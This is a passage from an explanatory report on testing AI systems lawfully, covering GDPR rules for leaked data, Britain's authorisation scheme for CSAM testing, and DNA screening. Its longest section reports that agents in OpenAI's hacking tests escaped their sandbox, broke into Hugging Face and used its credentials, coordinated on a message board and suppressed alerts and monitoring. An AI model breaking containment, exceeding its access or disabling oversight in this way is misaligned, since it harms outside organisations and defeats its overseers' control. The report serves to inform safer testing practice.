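Before publication, the researcher should remove anything that would let a reader identify someone. Blacking out the name may not be enough, because a reader may still be able to find the person by searching for an unusual job title and the name of a town left in an email signature. Direct quotations from online discussions cause the same problem. The Zurich team's summary reproduces part of a real Reddit discussion about teachers' pay, which the team had only "slightly edited and condensed", so a determined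 reader could probably find the original and the usernames of the people in it.

Ethics review is most useful when it happens early and covers what the researchers will do in practice. A committee that sees only a general aim, such as reducing polarisation, can't judge a bot that claims to be a trauma counsellor. It needs to see the prompts, examples of the output, the plan for personal data and the reasons for rejecting less intrusive designs. The researchers should return to the committee if any of these change. Independent testers often have no committee, but they can ask an experienced colleague with no stake in the results to review the study instead. Review protects participants much better if it can stop the study than if the researchers are free to ignore it.

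### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, including storing and deleting it. Purely personal or household activities are exempt, but a hobbyist who tests a company's chatbot and publishes the results probably can't rely on this exemption. The GDPR also protects information on the public web, so it could apply to an email signature that a model had memorised from an ordinary website. Britain kept a very similar law after it left the EU.

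A researcher who copies a leaked record and decides what to do with it is probably a "controller", the legal term for whoever is responsible for the data. If the researcher does this as part of a job, the controller is usually the employer. Even if the leak is entirely the company's fault, the researcher is still responsible for their own copy.

#### A legal reason to hold the data

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is seldom practical for leaked records, since the tester doesn't know whose data will appear. A public university may be able to show that the research is part of its official task. An independent tester would more likely rely on "legitimate interests". For this ground, the tester must have a genuine reason to use the data, such as getting a leak fixed, and must need the data for that purpose. The interests of the person concerned must not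 outweigh the tester's reason.

Careless testers may struggle to show that they needed to access or keep personal data. Ben, the hypothetical tester who got a chatbot to show him a stranger's tax return, could have used invented files instead. He could justify holding the return for an hour while he wrote his report more easily than he could justify looking for it, and he would find it very hard to justify keeping it for a future talk.

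The rules are stricter for sensitive information, which includes health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that they also apply to information that reveals such things indirectly, which matters for the kind of profiling the Zurich team did. There are exceptions for information that people have clearly made public themselves and for some scientific research that EU or national law allows. Someone who argues about immigration on Reddit has made that opinion public, but it is much less clear that they have made public the ethnicity a model guesses from 100 of their comments.

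It is uncertain whether the GDPR applied to the Zurich experiment. Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own data protection laws. But the GDPR also applies to organisations elsewhere if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and a forum with millions of users surely has some members there.

#### Telling the people affected

A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. The GDPR makes an exception, particularly for research, if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The controller must then protect people in other ways, for example by publishing general information about the study.

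When a single tax return has leaked, the company is usually better placed than Ben to contact the customer, who may be alarmed to hear from a stranger who has read it. Ben should ask the company to do this and keep a note of the request. The Zurich team would have found it harder to claim that contact was impossible, since its accounts were already writing to the people it profiled.

#### Keeping the data safe

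Controllers must protect personal data with security that matches the risk. A study that is likely to put many people at high risk, for example by collecting sensitive details on a large scale, also needs a written impact assessment before it starts. The assessment could be a useful substitute for an ethics review at a company that has no committee, because the researchers must explain why they need the data and what could go wrong.

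If someone steals a researcher's laptop with leaked records on it, the researcher may have to report the theft as a new data breach. The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected, but usually not if strong encryption makes the data unreadable. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring controllers to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, so researchers should check the current rule.

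The company whose system leaked has the same duty, and it may first learn of the breach from a researcher's report. Ben can make its decision easier by saying how many records he saw, what they contained, whether anyone else had access to his copy and when he deleted it.

#### Evidence without the personal details

Researchers may sometimes keep personal data longer for scientific purposes if they take precautions, such as replacing names with codes. The coded data still counts as personal data for anyone who can link the codes back to the names. A team that wants to share its dataset with other researchers may therefore need to remove much more than the names.

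Controllers must also be able to show that they followed the rules, which matters especially if the researcher later has to convince a prosecutor of their good faith. In most cases, the researcher can delete the leaked content quickly and keep the test log as evidence, after adding the date of deletion and removing any personal details from the prompts.

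## Testing for illegal images: Britain's authorisation scheme

British law makes it a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether it is a photograph or the output of an AI model, with a few narrow defences. Someone who tests whether an image model can produce CSAM therefore creates illegal material if the model produces any. They can't argue afterwards that the test was careful, as a tester could after coming across a stranger's tax return and deleting it.

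Synthetic images can harm real children too. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that offenders may train a model on images of real abuse, alter an ordinary photograph of a child, or produce an image that resembles someone identifiable. A tester with good motives can't be sure of avoiding these harms.

The law let developers build a filter against CSAM, but they could not safely test it by trying to get past it. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, warned that testers risked committing an offence even if they made an image by accident.

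### The figures behind the change

On November 12, 2025, the government announced that it would let authorised bodies run these tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) supported the plan with IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. Both figures cover January to October, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). BABL AI's *UK Unveils New Law to Stop AI Models From Generating Child Abuse* (2025) adds that images of children under three rose from five to 92 and 56% of the illegal AI images were in the most serious legal category.

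Growth looks slower when measured by images and videos instead of reports. In *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF said it had identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The two counts can differ because one report can lead to many images. The IWF (2026) found more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so growth seems to have sped up since.

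These figures show a serious problem, but not how much of it testing could prevent. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that offenders make many of the images with open-source models whose training data included real abuse. Testing a company's next model before release doesn't stop offenders from using older models they already have.

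### What the Act allows

The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The section has been in force since June 29, but it creates no defence until ministers make the regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must first approve. Ministers did not appear to have made any by early December 2026. If they had not, even the IWF can't rely on the new defence yet. Anyone planning a test should check that the regulations exist and get a written authorisation.

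The Act doesn't limit authorisation to particular professions or organisations. The government has mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says ministers could also authorise people within government. AISI expects only "a small number of organisations" to qualify. A university team could apply in principle, but an independent researcher seems unlikely to be authorised.

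Authorised testers may investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to make prohibited material, or whether people could use it that way. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of adults made without their consent. The Act's list of offences doesn't include those in the Computer Misuse Act, so an authorised charity would still need a company's permission to enter its systems.

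Some testers will need the defence even if they never produce an image. The Act creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years, although this had not come into force by August 2026. The offence covers tools made or adapted to create CSAM. It would not cover a general image model just because a user could misuse it, but it would cover a version that an offender had trained further for this purpose. A researcher who downloaded that version to study it could try to prove that they were preventing or investigating crime, which is a defence to this offence but would not cover any images the tool produced.

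#### Handling the material

The Act contains no rules on how testers must store, view or delete the images. It leaves the conditions to the regulations or the Secretary of State. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" without describing them. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned to bring together experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers, who may find the work distressing. AISI is helping the Home Office design the conditions.

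The hardest decision may be whether testers can keep any images. Software could classify each output and delete it immediately, so people would rarely have to look at one. But someone would have to check the software's classifications, and a developer might want to keep examples to confirm that a fix had worked.

Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to cover the cost of the scheme. The regulations may also make it an offence to break the conditions, punishable by a fine. A fine seems light for someone who used an authorisation as cover for collecting images. Such a person would presumably fall outside the defence and be liable for the ordinary offences, but the regulations need to make this clear.

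One authorisation system will cover the whole United Kingdom. In the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a committee asked why Scottish ministers would not have the power to authorise testers themselves. The UK government replied that separate systems could have different criteria and safeguards, which would create legal uncertainty for testers. The committee pointed out that the two parliaments could have coordinated their rules instead.

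#### Why status matters more here

The scheme protects people whom the government has chosen in advance. Choosing people by status was a weakness in the reported plan for a hacking defence, but it is easier to justify for CSAM. A security researcher's methods and records usually help to show good faith. In CSAM testing, however, an offender who wants the images and a researcher who wants to fix the model might enter the same prompts and get the same result, and reporting an image quickly doesn't undo its creation. Advance approval also lets someone inspect the tester's security before any images exist.

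### Should testing be compulsory?

Section 111 doesn't require any developer to test. Some campaigners wanted more, and a group of peers led by Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to the *Crime and Policing Bill* that would have required online services, including those that offer language models, to assess the risk that people could use them to make CSAM. Companies under the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom, the regulator. The duty is not among the sections on image generators in the final Act. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF still asks for a legal requirement that AI products be safe by design.

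A voluntary scheme is likely to attract the companies that already take the problem seriously. A careless developer can opt out, which saves money and avoids revealing anything awkward about its model. But requiring every developer to run direct tests would lead far more companies to produce illegal images, including small firms with weak security. A better approach might be to require all developers to assess the risk, as the peers proposed, and have a few authorised bodies test directly where the assessment suggests a need.

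Neither approach would be enough on its own. AISI warns that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own computers. In December 2025 it published a safety protocol with Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology to protect children. The protocol also covers websites that host models, which can remove harmful models after release.

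### No federal protection in the United States

American developers and researchers have no federal protection for this kind of test, according to Mithani. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research covers only hacking charges. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state exception can't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a July 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, told Mithani that testers were working "with one hand tied behind their backs". Pfefferkorn thinks a narrow safe harbour passed by Congress would be the most effective remedy. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Companies could also make private agreements with the department,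 but this would be too slow for the whole industry.

As with developers' own safe harbours, the main worry is that offenders would pose as researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. This would make false claims easier to detect, but it would leave out independent researchers unless a developer hired them, and a developer might not hire its critics. The protection also faces a political obstacle, as Pfefferkorn has heard the argument in Congress that protecting these tests would help big technology companies that deserve punishment.

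Newser reports that Pfefferkorn repeated the call for a safe harbour after a scandal over images made with xAI's Grok. In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026), OpenAI asked the states to protect good-faith safety research and red teaming, and asked federal policymakers for clear protection for tests that involve images. OpenAI would itself benefit from this protection, though it says the protection should not cover negligent or reckless conduct.

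OpenAI also wants states to make clear that trying to create CSAM is a crime even if the model refuses. This would help police stop offenders earlier. But without a safe harbour, the change would also put researchers at greater risk, because a test could lead to a charge even when the safeguards worked.

A bill in Congress, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, deals with a related problem, CSAM in training data. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced it in July 2025. Senator Cornyn's office says that many companies don't screen their data because there is so much of it. According to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, the bill would have a federal standards agency write a voluntary screening framework, and would give companies that followed it some immunity from civil lawsuits. It would not protect anyone who generated CSAM in a test, and Congress.wiki shows no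 progress since the bill was introduced. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals mainly with publishing intimate images without consent.

### Testing without authorisation

People without authorisation have to use indirect tests. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends that lawyers and child safety specialists help decide what a team can test directly and where it needs a lawful substitute.

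#### Testing separate abilities

Thorn suggests that a model can probably produce CSAM if it can produce both images of children and images of nude adults. A tester can check for each ability separately. Finding both is a useful warning sign, especially for a developer deciding what to remove from its training data.

A model that fails one of the two checks may still be dangerous. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about early results from a model trained after about 94% of the images of a concept, such as children, had been removed from its data. The model could still combine that concept with another, drawing a child wearing glasses. The experiment used a harmless combination, so it doesn't prove that the same would happen with CSAM, but it suggests that developers shouldn't treat filtered data as proof of safety.

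The check can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may have both abilities but also a filter that reliably stops people from combining them. Testing the abilities separately can't show whether that filter works, which is often what the developer most needs to know.

#### Using lawful stand-ins

A developer can test the filter itself by using a harmless stand-in. For example, the developer could set the filter to block pictures of purple umbrellas and measure how often testers get past it. The testers could then try many methods without creating anything illegal. The result may not carry over to CSAM, because a filter that recognises umbrellas well can still be bad at judging whether someone in a picture is a child. Offenders may also try harder to get past the real filter than testers did with the stand-in.

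Testers need to choose stand-ins carefully. In Britain, a drawing or cartoon can be a "prohibited image" of a child, so changing the style of the picture doesn't make the test legal. Sexual images of a real adult made without that person's consent can also be illegal.

#### Checking the training data

Developers can look for known CSAM in their training data without opening the files. Software compares each file's hash, or digital fingerprint, with the hashes of images that an authorised body has verified as CSAM. Thorn (2025), which sells detection tools, advises developers to remove any matches from the data and report them. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes combining hash matching with other filters. Runway also tests its models before release, "to the extent legally permissible".

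Matching finds only images that someone has already verified and fingerprinted. Software can flag suspicious new images, but a person with the authority to view them has to confirm what they are. General filters for adult content are a poor substitute because they may miss signs specific to CSAM, as Thorn warns in *Safety by Design one year of progress*. Even if the training data were clean, a model could still combine two lawful concepts into an illegal image.

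Outside researchers usually can't check a closed model's training data. Those who build detection tools depend on partners with permission to store and review CSAM. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that waiting for those partners' feedback slows the work, and that Thorn avoids some red teaming because it can't tell which parts are legally risky.

#### If a test produces an illegal image

Even a careful indirect test can produce CSAM by accident. The Tech Coalition advises companies to decide beforehand how to respond and where to report it. In the United States, companies report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In Britain, the IWF takes reports.

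The tester should stop immediately and should not take a screenshot, show the image to a colleague or attach it to a bug report, since each of these could be a further offence. The report can instead describe the model, the time and the circumstances. The tester should ask the authority and a lawyer before deleting anything. Leaked personal data should usually be deleted quickly, but American companies that report CSAM to NCMEC must preserve the reported material for a year. Prompt reporting helps to show that the result was an accident, but it doesn't give the tester permission to repeat the test.

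The Tech Coalition has created a standard form for companies that report AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. It lets them explain that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that police don't waste time looking for one. The form may also make companies less afraid of looking bad. A company that tests thoroughly will probably have more accidents to report than one that hardly tests, and the Tech Coalition notes that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million.

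## Keeping a test contained: OpenAI's cyber tests and the Hugging Face intrusion

An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so a test can harm outsiders the tester never meant to involve. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California sued OpenAI over the tests four months later. Much of the suit is still allegation, but OpenAI has published enough about its own mistakes for other testers to learn from them.

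### How the intrusion came to light

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The results help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI ran its models without some of their usual safeguards to see the most they could do, and relied on a sandbox to keep them away from other people's systems. It wanted the agents to work out each attack themselves, but some looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers.

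Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and published a statement on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had got into the servers behind its live service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

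On July 19, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in the company's research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, calling the case "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face then published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported on July 29. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26.

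In that report, OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11–13, so about a week passed between its end and OpenAI's call to Hugging Face. California says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, while OpenAI's July announcement says its own security team discovered the activity. The August report partly supports both accounts. OpenAI's own alert flagged the activity, but its staff could determine what the agents had done outside only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the attack publicly.

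The best-known figures come from California's complaint. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, taking some 17,600 actions, and about 1,200 had used an improvised message board to share what they found. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) had given the same agent counts in September, so they did not originate with the suit. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* spreads the 17,600 actions over four and a half days, a period that probably includes what the agents did before they got into Hugging Face.

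### Whose customers were affected

In its report, OpenAI says the activity "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data", its products or their availability. This covers only OpenAI's customers, so it does not rule out losses among Hugging Face's customers.

Hugging Face said on July 16 that the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, according to Agentpedia. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. That finding does not show who read private files, but it mattered to the many developers who download the public models and datasets, because a tampered model could have spread the damage much further.

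OpenAI's report gives some of that information. Agents read rows from private datasets, downloaded a large private file from a user's account, and copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Some of the private data ended up in public repositories on Hugging Face, where a stranger could have found it, although the agents had encrypted part of it. A person whose data was in one of those datasets would learn very little from the sentence about OpenAI's customers.

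In an update on July 28, OpenAI said that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read. It said it was notifying the services' owners and had seen no evidence of broader harm to those providers.

A tester reporting an accident should therefore describe the effect on everyone the test reached, covering the people who never agreed to the test before the tester's own customers.

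### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state doesn't identify a customer who lost money. The case under this law depends heavily on what OpenAI promised. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.

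A public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state's nuisance claim concerns the danger of the tests themselves, regardless of what OpenAI had said about them. Hugging Face is only one company, so the state argues that a future loss of control could threaten almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. It also alleges similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI could reply that a series of separate accidents, most of them small, isn't a condition that affects the public at large.

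Developers would have different incentives if only one of the two theories succeeded. They could respond to the risk of a deception claim by promising less, but they could avoid a nuisance claim only by making their tests safer.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests and to give up profits from the practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Counting one violation for each user who received a misleading promise would produce a far larger total. The order to change practices may matter more than either sum.

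#### Safeguards

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while experimenting with them. OpenAI agrees that it did so in this case. It had a reason, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. The two sides disagree over what should have replaced those protections. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's description of the test environment as "flawed and exploitable". OpenAI calls the same environment secure in one part of its report and concedes in another that its controls needed strengthening.

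#### Warning signs

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already got out. The strongest evidence for this comes from OpenAI's report, which gives the dates:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
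- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. By July 8, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. This makes it less likely that OpenAI deliberately risked an attack, but it also means that what one team had seen in May did not reach the people who could act on it. It is for a court to decide whether the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the state claims, though it was certainly easier to foresee after July 5.

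#### Monitoring

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published policy for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring the policy called for. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had used them mainly on its own coding agents and much less on research tests.

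OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is useful to other developers, and awkward for OpenAI, because it suggests that OpenAI could have built a workable precaution beforehand. The estimate may be generous because OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what the agents had done.

#### Candour

The complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public log lists 28 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). The two counts may not measure the same thing, since an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website could count as a loss of control without harming anybody. The state says it can't judge this because OpenAI has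 refused to give details of every incident. It also says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily edited messages.

Other states had complained about secrecy before California did. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the coalition thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" AI behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

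### OpenAI's reply and the other cases

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, though only from September 25 to October 1, according to the complaint.

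The claim that others share the problem has some support. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court might find it unfair to hold one company to a standard that nobody in the industry meets. But the argument could also hurt OpenAI. If every laboratory knew that models cheat on tests and look for ways around restrictions, OpenAI can't easily claim that nobody could have expected the attack.

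OpenAI also faces a private lawsuit over its agents' attacks. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the suit on September 30, along with Anthropic's warning that liability for an autonomous agent's actions is legally unsettled. Private claimants usually seek compensation for their own losses, so this case could show who pays for a clean-up, which the state's suit may never resolve.

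The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law, including the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so its questions may resemble California's. The subpoenas demand evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

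### Containing a test that uses agents

Anyone can now rent an agent and tell it to look for flaws, though few testers have OpenAI's models or budget. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are to isolate whatever runs code and to watch the credentials that could turn a small foothold into a serious breach, and that these lessons are older than AI. But a mistake can now grow more quickly. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one machine to administrative control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, less time than many testers leave a program running unattended.

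#### No route to live systems

OpenAI's test had no direct internet access, but that wasn't enough to contain it. Indirect connections also matter, including those through internal services that other teams share. The safest arrangement is to copy everything the agent needs into the test environment beforehand and then disconnect the environment. If a test needs some outside access, the tester should allow only a short list of destinations and enforce that list with two separate controls. OpenAI now requires two layers of network isolation for its riskiest tests, so that a single failure doesn't let the agent out.

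Testers should also consider whether they need to remove a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Testing a model's maximum ability requires removing some of that protection, but a researcher who only wants to know whether an agent falls for a prompt injection can leave it on.

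#### Dummy targets and credentials

An agent can practise on an invented company with invented staff and files, much as the hypothetical tester Cleo used her own accounts and made-up documents. Every password in the environment should be fake or open nothing outside it. The tester can also plant a canary, such as a key that the task never requires. Any attempt to use that key is a clear sign that the agent has gone beyond its instructions. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires of this kind.

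OpenAI's internal tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent under pressure to solve a task it can't solve honestly is more likely to try to cheat, so testers should confirm that each task has a solution and keep the answers where the agent can't reach them.

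#### Someone who can stop the test

The alert of June 27 worked and staff traced it to the right test, but the decision to let the run continue was a mistake. Testers can avoid making that judgement under pressure by setting a rule in advance that a test stops if the agent touches anything outside its scope, and restarts only when someone understands what happened. OpenAI has moved towards this. Its staff should now pause a test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, and the company is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

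If tests stop by default, false alarms will interrupt useful work, sometimes at night. This is a minor inconvenience for a bounty hunter with one agent. A laboratory that runs thousands of tests at once will be disrupted more, but it can also do more damage.

The monitor has to be out of the agent's reach. According to Boone, the complaint claims that OpenAI found in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An agent that controls a computer may be able to edit the logs on it, so the tester should send a copy of the logs to a separate machine. In Congress, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill, which cites the Hugging Face case, would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their systems.

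#### Limits on time and spending

OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. It had given some of them far more computing time to reason than its customers can buy. A cap on run time and spending therefore helps contain a test as well as limit its cost, because it ends the test before a stuck agent has tried everything.

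A short test can underestimate how dangerous a model is, because a criminal with money will not stop after an hour. Testers can deal with this by raising the time limit in stages and reading the logs before each increase. They would still find out what the model can do with more time, but they would have a chance to notice trouble before letting it run longer.

#### A contact plan and prompt notice

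Before the test starts, the tester should list the organisations the test could reach if containment failed, including the tester's own hosting provider and the software's supplier, with a security contact for each. The list can't cover everyone. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, had planned for its agents to reach Hugging Face. The tester can partly make up for this by adding a name and contact address to any traffic that leaves the environment, similar to the header that Belgium's cybersecurity centre recommends, so that a victim would know within minutes whom to call.

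OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly, on the same day it connected the two incidents. The notice still came too late to help, because Hugging Face had already contained the attack without knowing who was behind it and, according to Not For Private Gain, had reported it to law enforcement. A tester can't warn anyone until its own monitoring detects the problem. A tester who suspects that an agent has got out should send a short warning straight away, even if some of the details turn out to be wrong. The warning should give the times, the accounts and addresses the agent used, and what the agent may have copied. The tester should then offer to preserve the logs and ask the affected organization how it wants to handle any data.

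Testers should not wait for a law to require this. California's law on advanced AI gives large developers 15 days to report losses of control that lead to injury or damage, and 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to Fortune (2026). But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the state, and the company with intruders on its servers needs to know first.

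### Good faith when nobody intended the harm

OpenAI can reasonably claim that its purpose was in good faith. It was measuring a danger to build safeguards against it, and it gained nothing from Hugging Face's files. Its conduct afterwards also supports the claim. It reported the software flaws its agents had discovered to the company that could fix them, accepted an outside review by two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, and published a long account of its own errors. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration.

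How OpenAI ran the tests is harder to defend, because good faith under the federal charging policy also depends on precautions. A sandbox is one such precaution. In May, OpenAI could fairly have said that its agents had surprised it. But by July 7 it knew that agents in the same series of tests had taken over part of its own infrastructure. Restarting the tests then, with repairs that lasted about a day, looks much less careful. Good faith can weaken during a project, since each warning changes what a careful tester would do next.

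Intent matters a great deal in criminal law, including under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face, so prosecuting the staff would be difficult in Britain and probably in most other places. In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit viewed AI agents as tools. That doesn't settle the question of intent here, because Perplexity's users had sent their agent to Amazon, whereas OpenAI's staff had sent theirs to solve puzzles in a closed environment.

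It is fair to hold the tester responsible for choosing the model, removing its safeguards, setting the goal and deciding how closely to watch, even if the agent's later steps came as a surprise. A rule that no human is responsible for such an attack would let testers escape blame by supervising less. It would also give real attackers an excuse, since any of them could claim that an agent had misunderstood its instructions. Civil law already holds people responsible for unintended harm in many areas. For example, a demolition firm that accidentally damages the house next door usually has to pay for it.

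The same reasoning applies on a small scale. Suppose Ben, the hypothetical tester who got a chatbot to show him a stranger's tax return, tells an agent to "find a leak" and goes to bed. By morning it has opened 200 tax returns. Ben didn't choose to open any of them, but he gave the agent a goal it could reach by reading strangers' files and set nothing to make it stop. If he had limited it to two accounts of his own and set it to halt at the first unfamiliar name, and it had opened only one stranger's return, the harm would have been smaller and his claim of good faith far stronger. His instructions and settings would be the best evidence of what he had tried to prevent, so he should save them before the agent starts.

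Testers like Ben may struggle to meet reporting deadlines. A tester who leaves an agent running unattended over a weekend could miss Belgium's 24-hour deadline before reading the first log, and a court may not accept being asleep as an excuse. Anyone who relies on Belgian law should run agents only when someone is available to read the alerts.

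## Publishing dangerous findings: AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Even a perfectly contained test can lead to harm if its results show criminals how to repeat it. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 carried this risk. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues from DNA suppliers, software makers and nonprofits had used AI to redesign harmful proteins, and many of the new versions got past the software that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The flaw was in the screening software, since the AI tools had worked as intended. The team kept the flaw confidential until suppliers had a fix, and it still restricts access to the most sensitive data.

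### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and DNA carries the instructions for making them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that a scientist who wants to study a protein can order the DNA for it from a specialist supplier and receive a vial within days. Someone could also order DNA for a toxin, so suppliers check orders before making anything.

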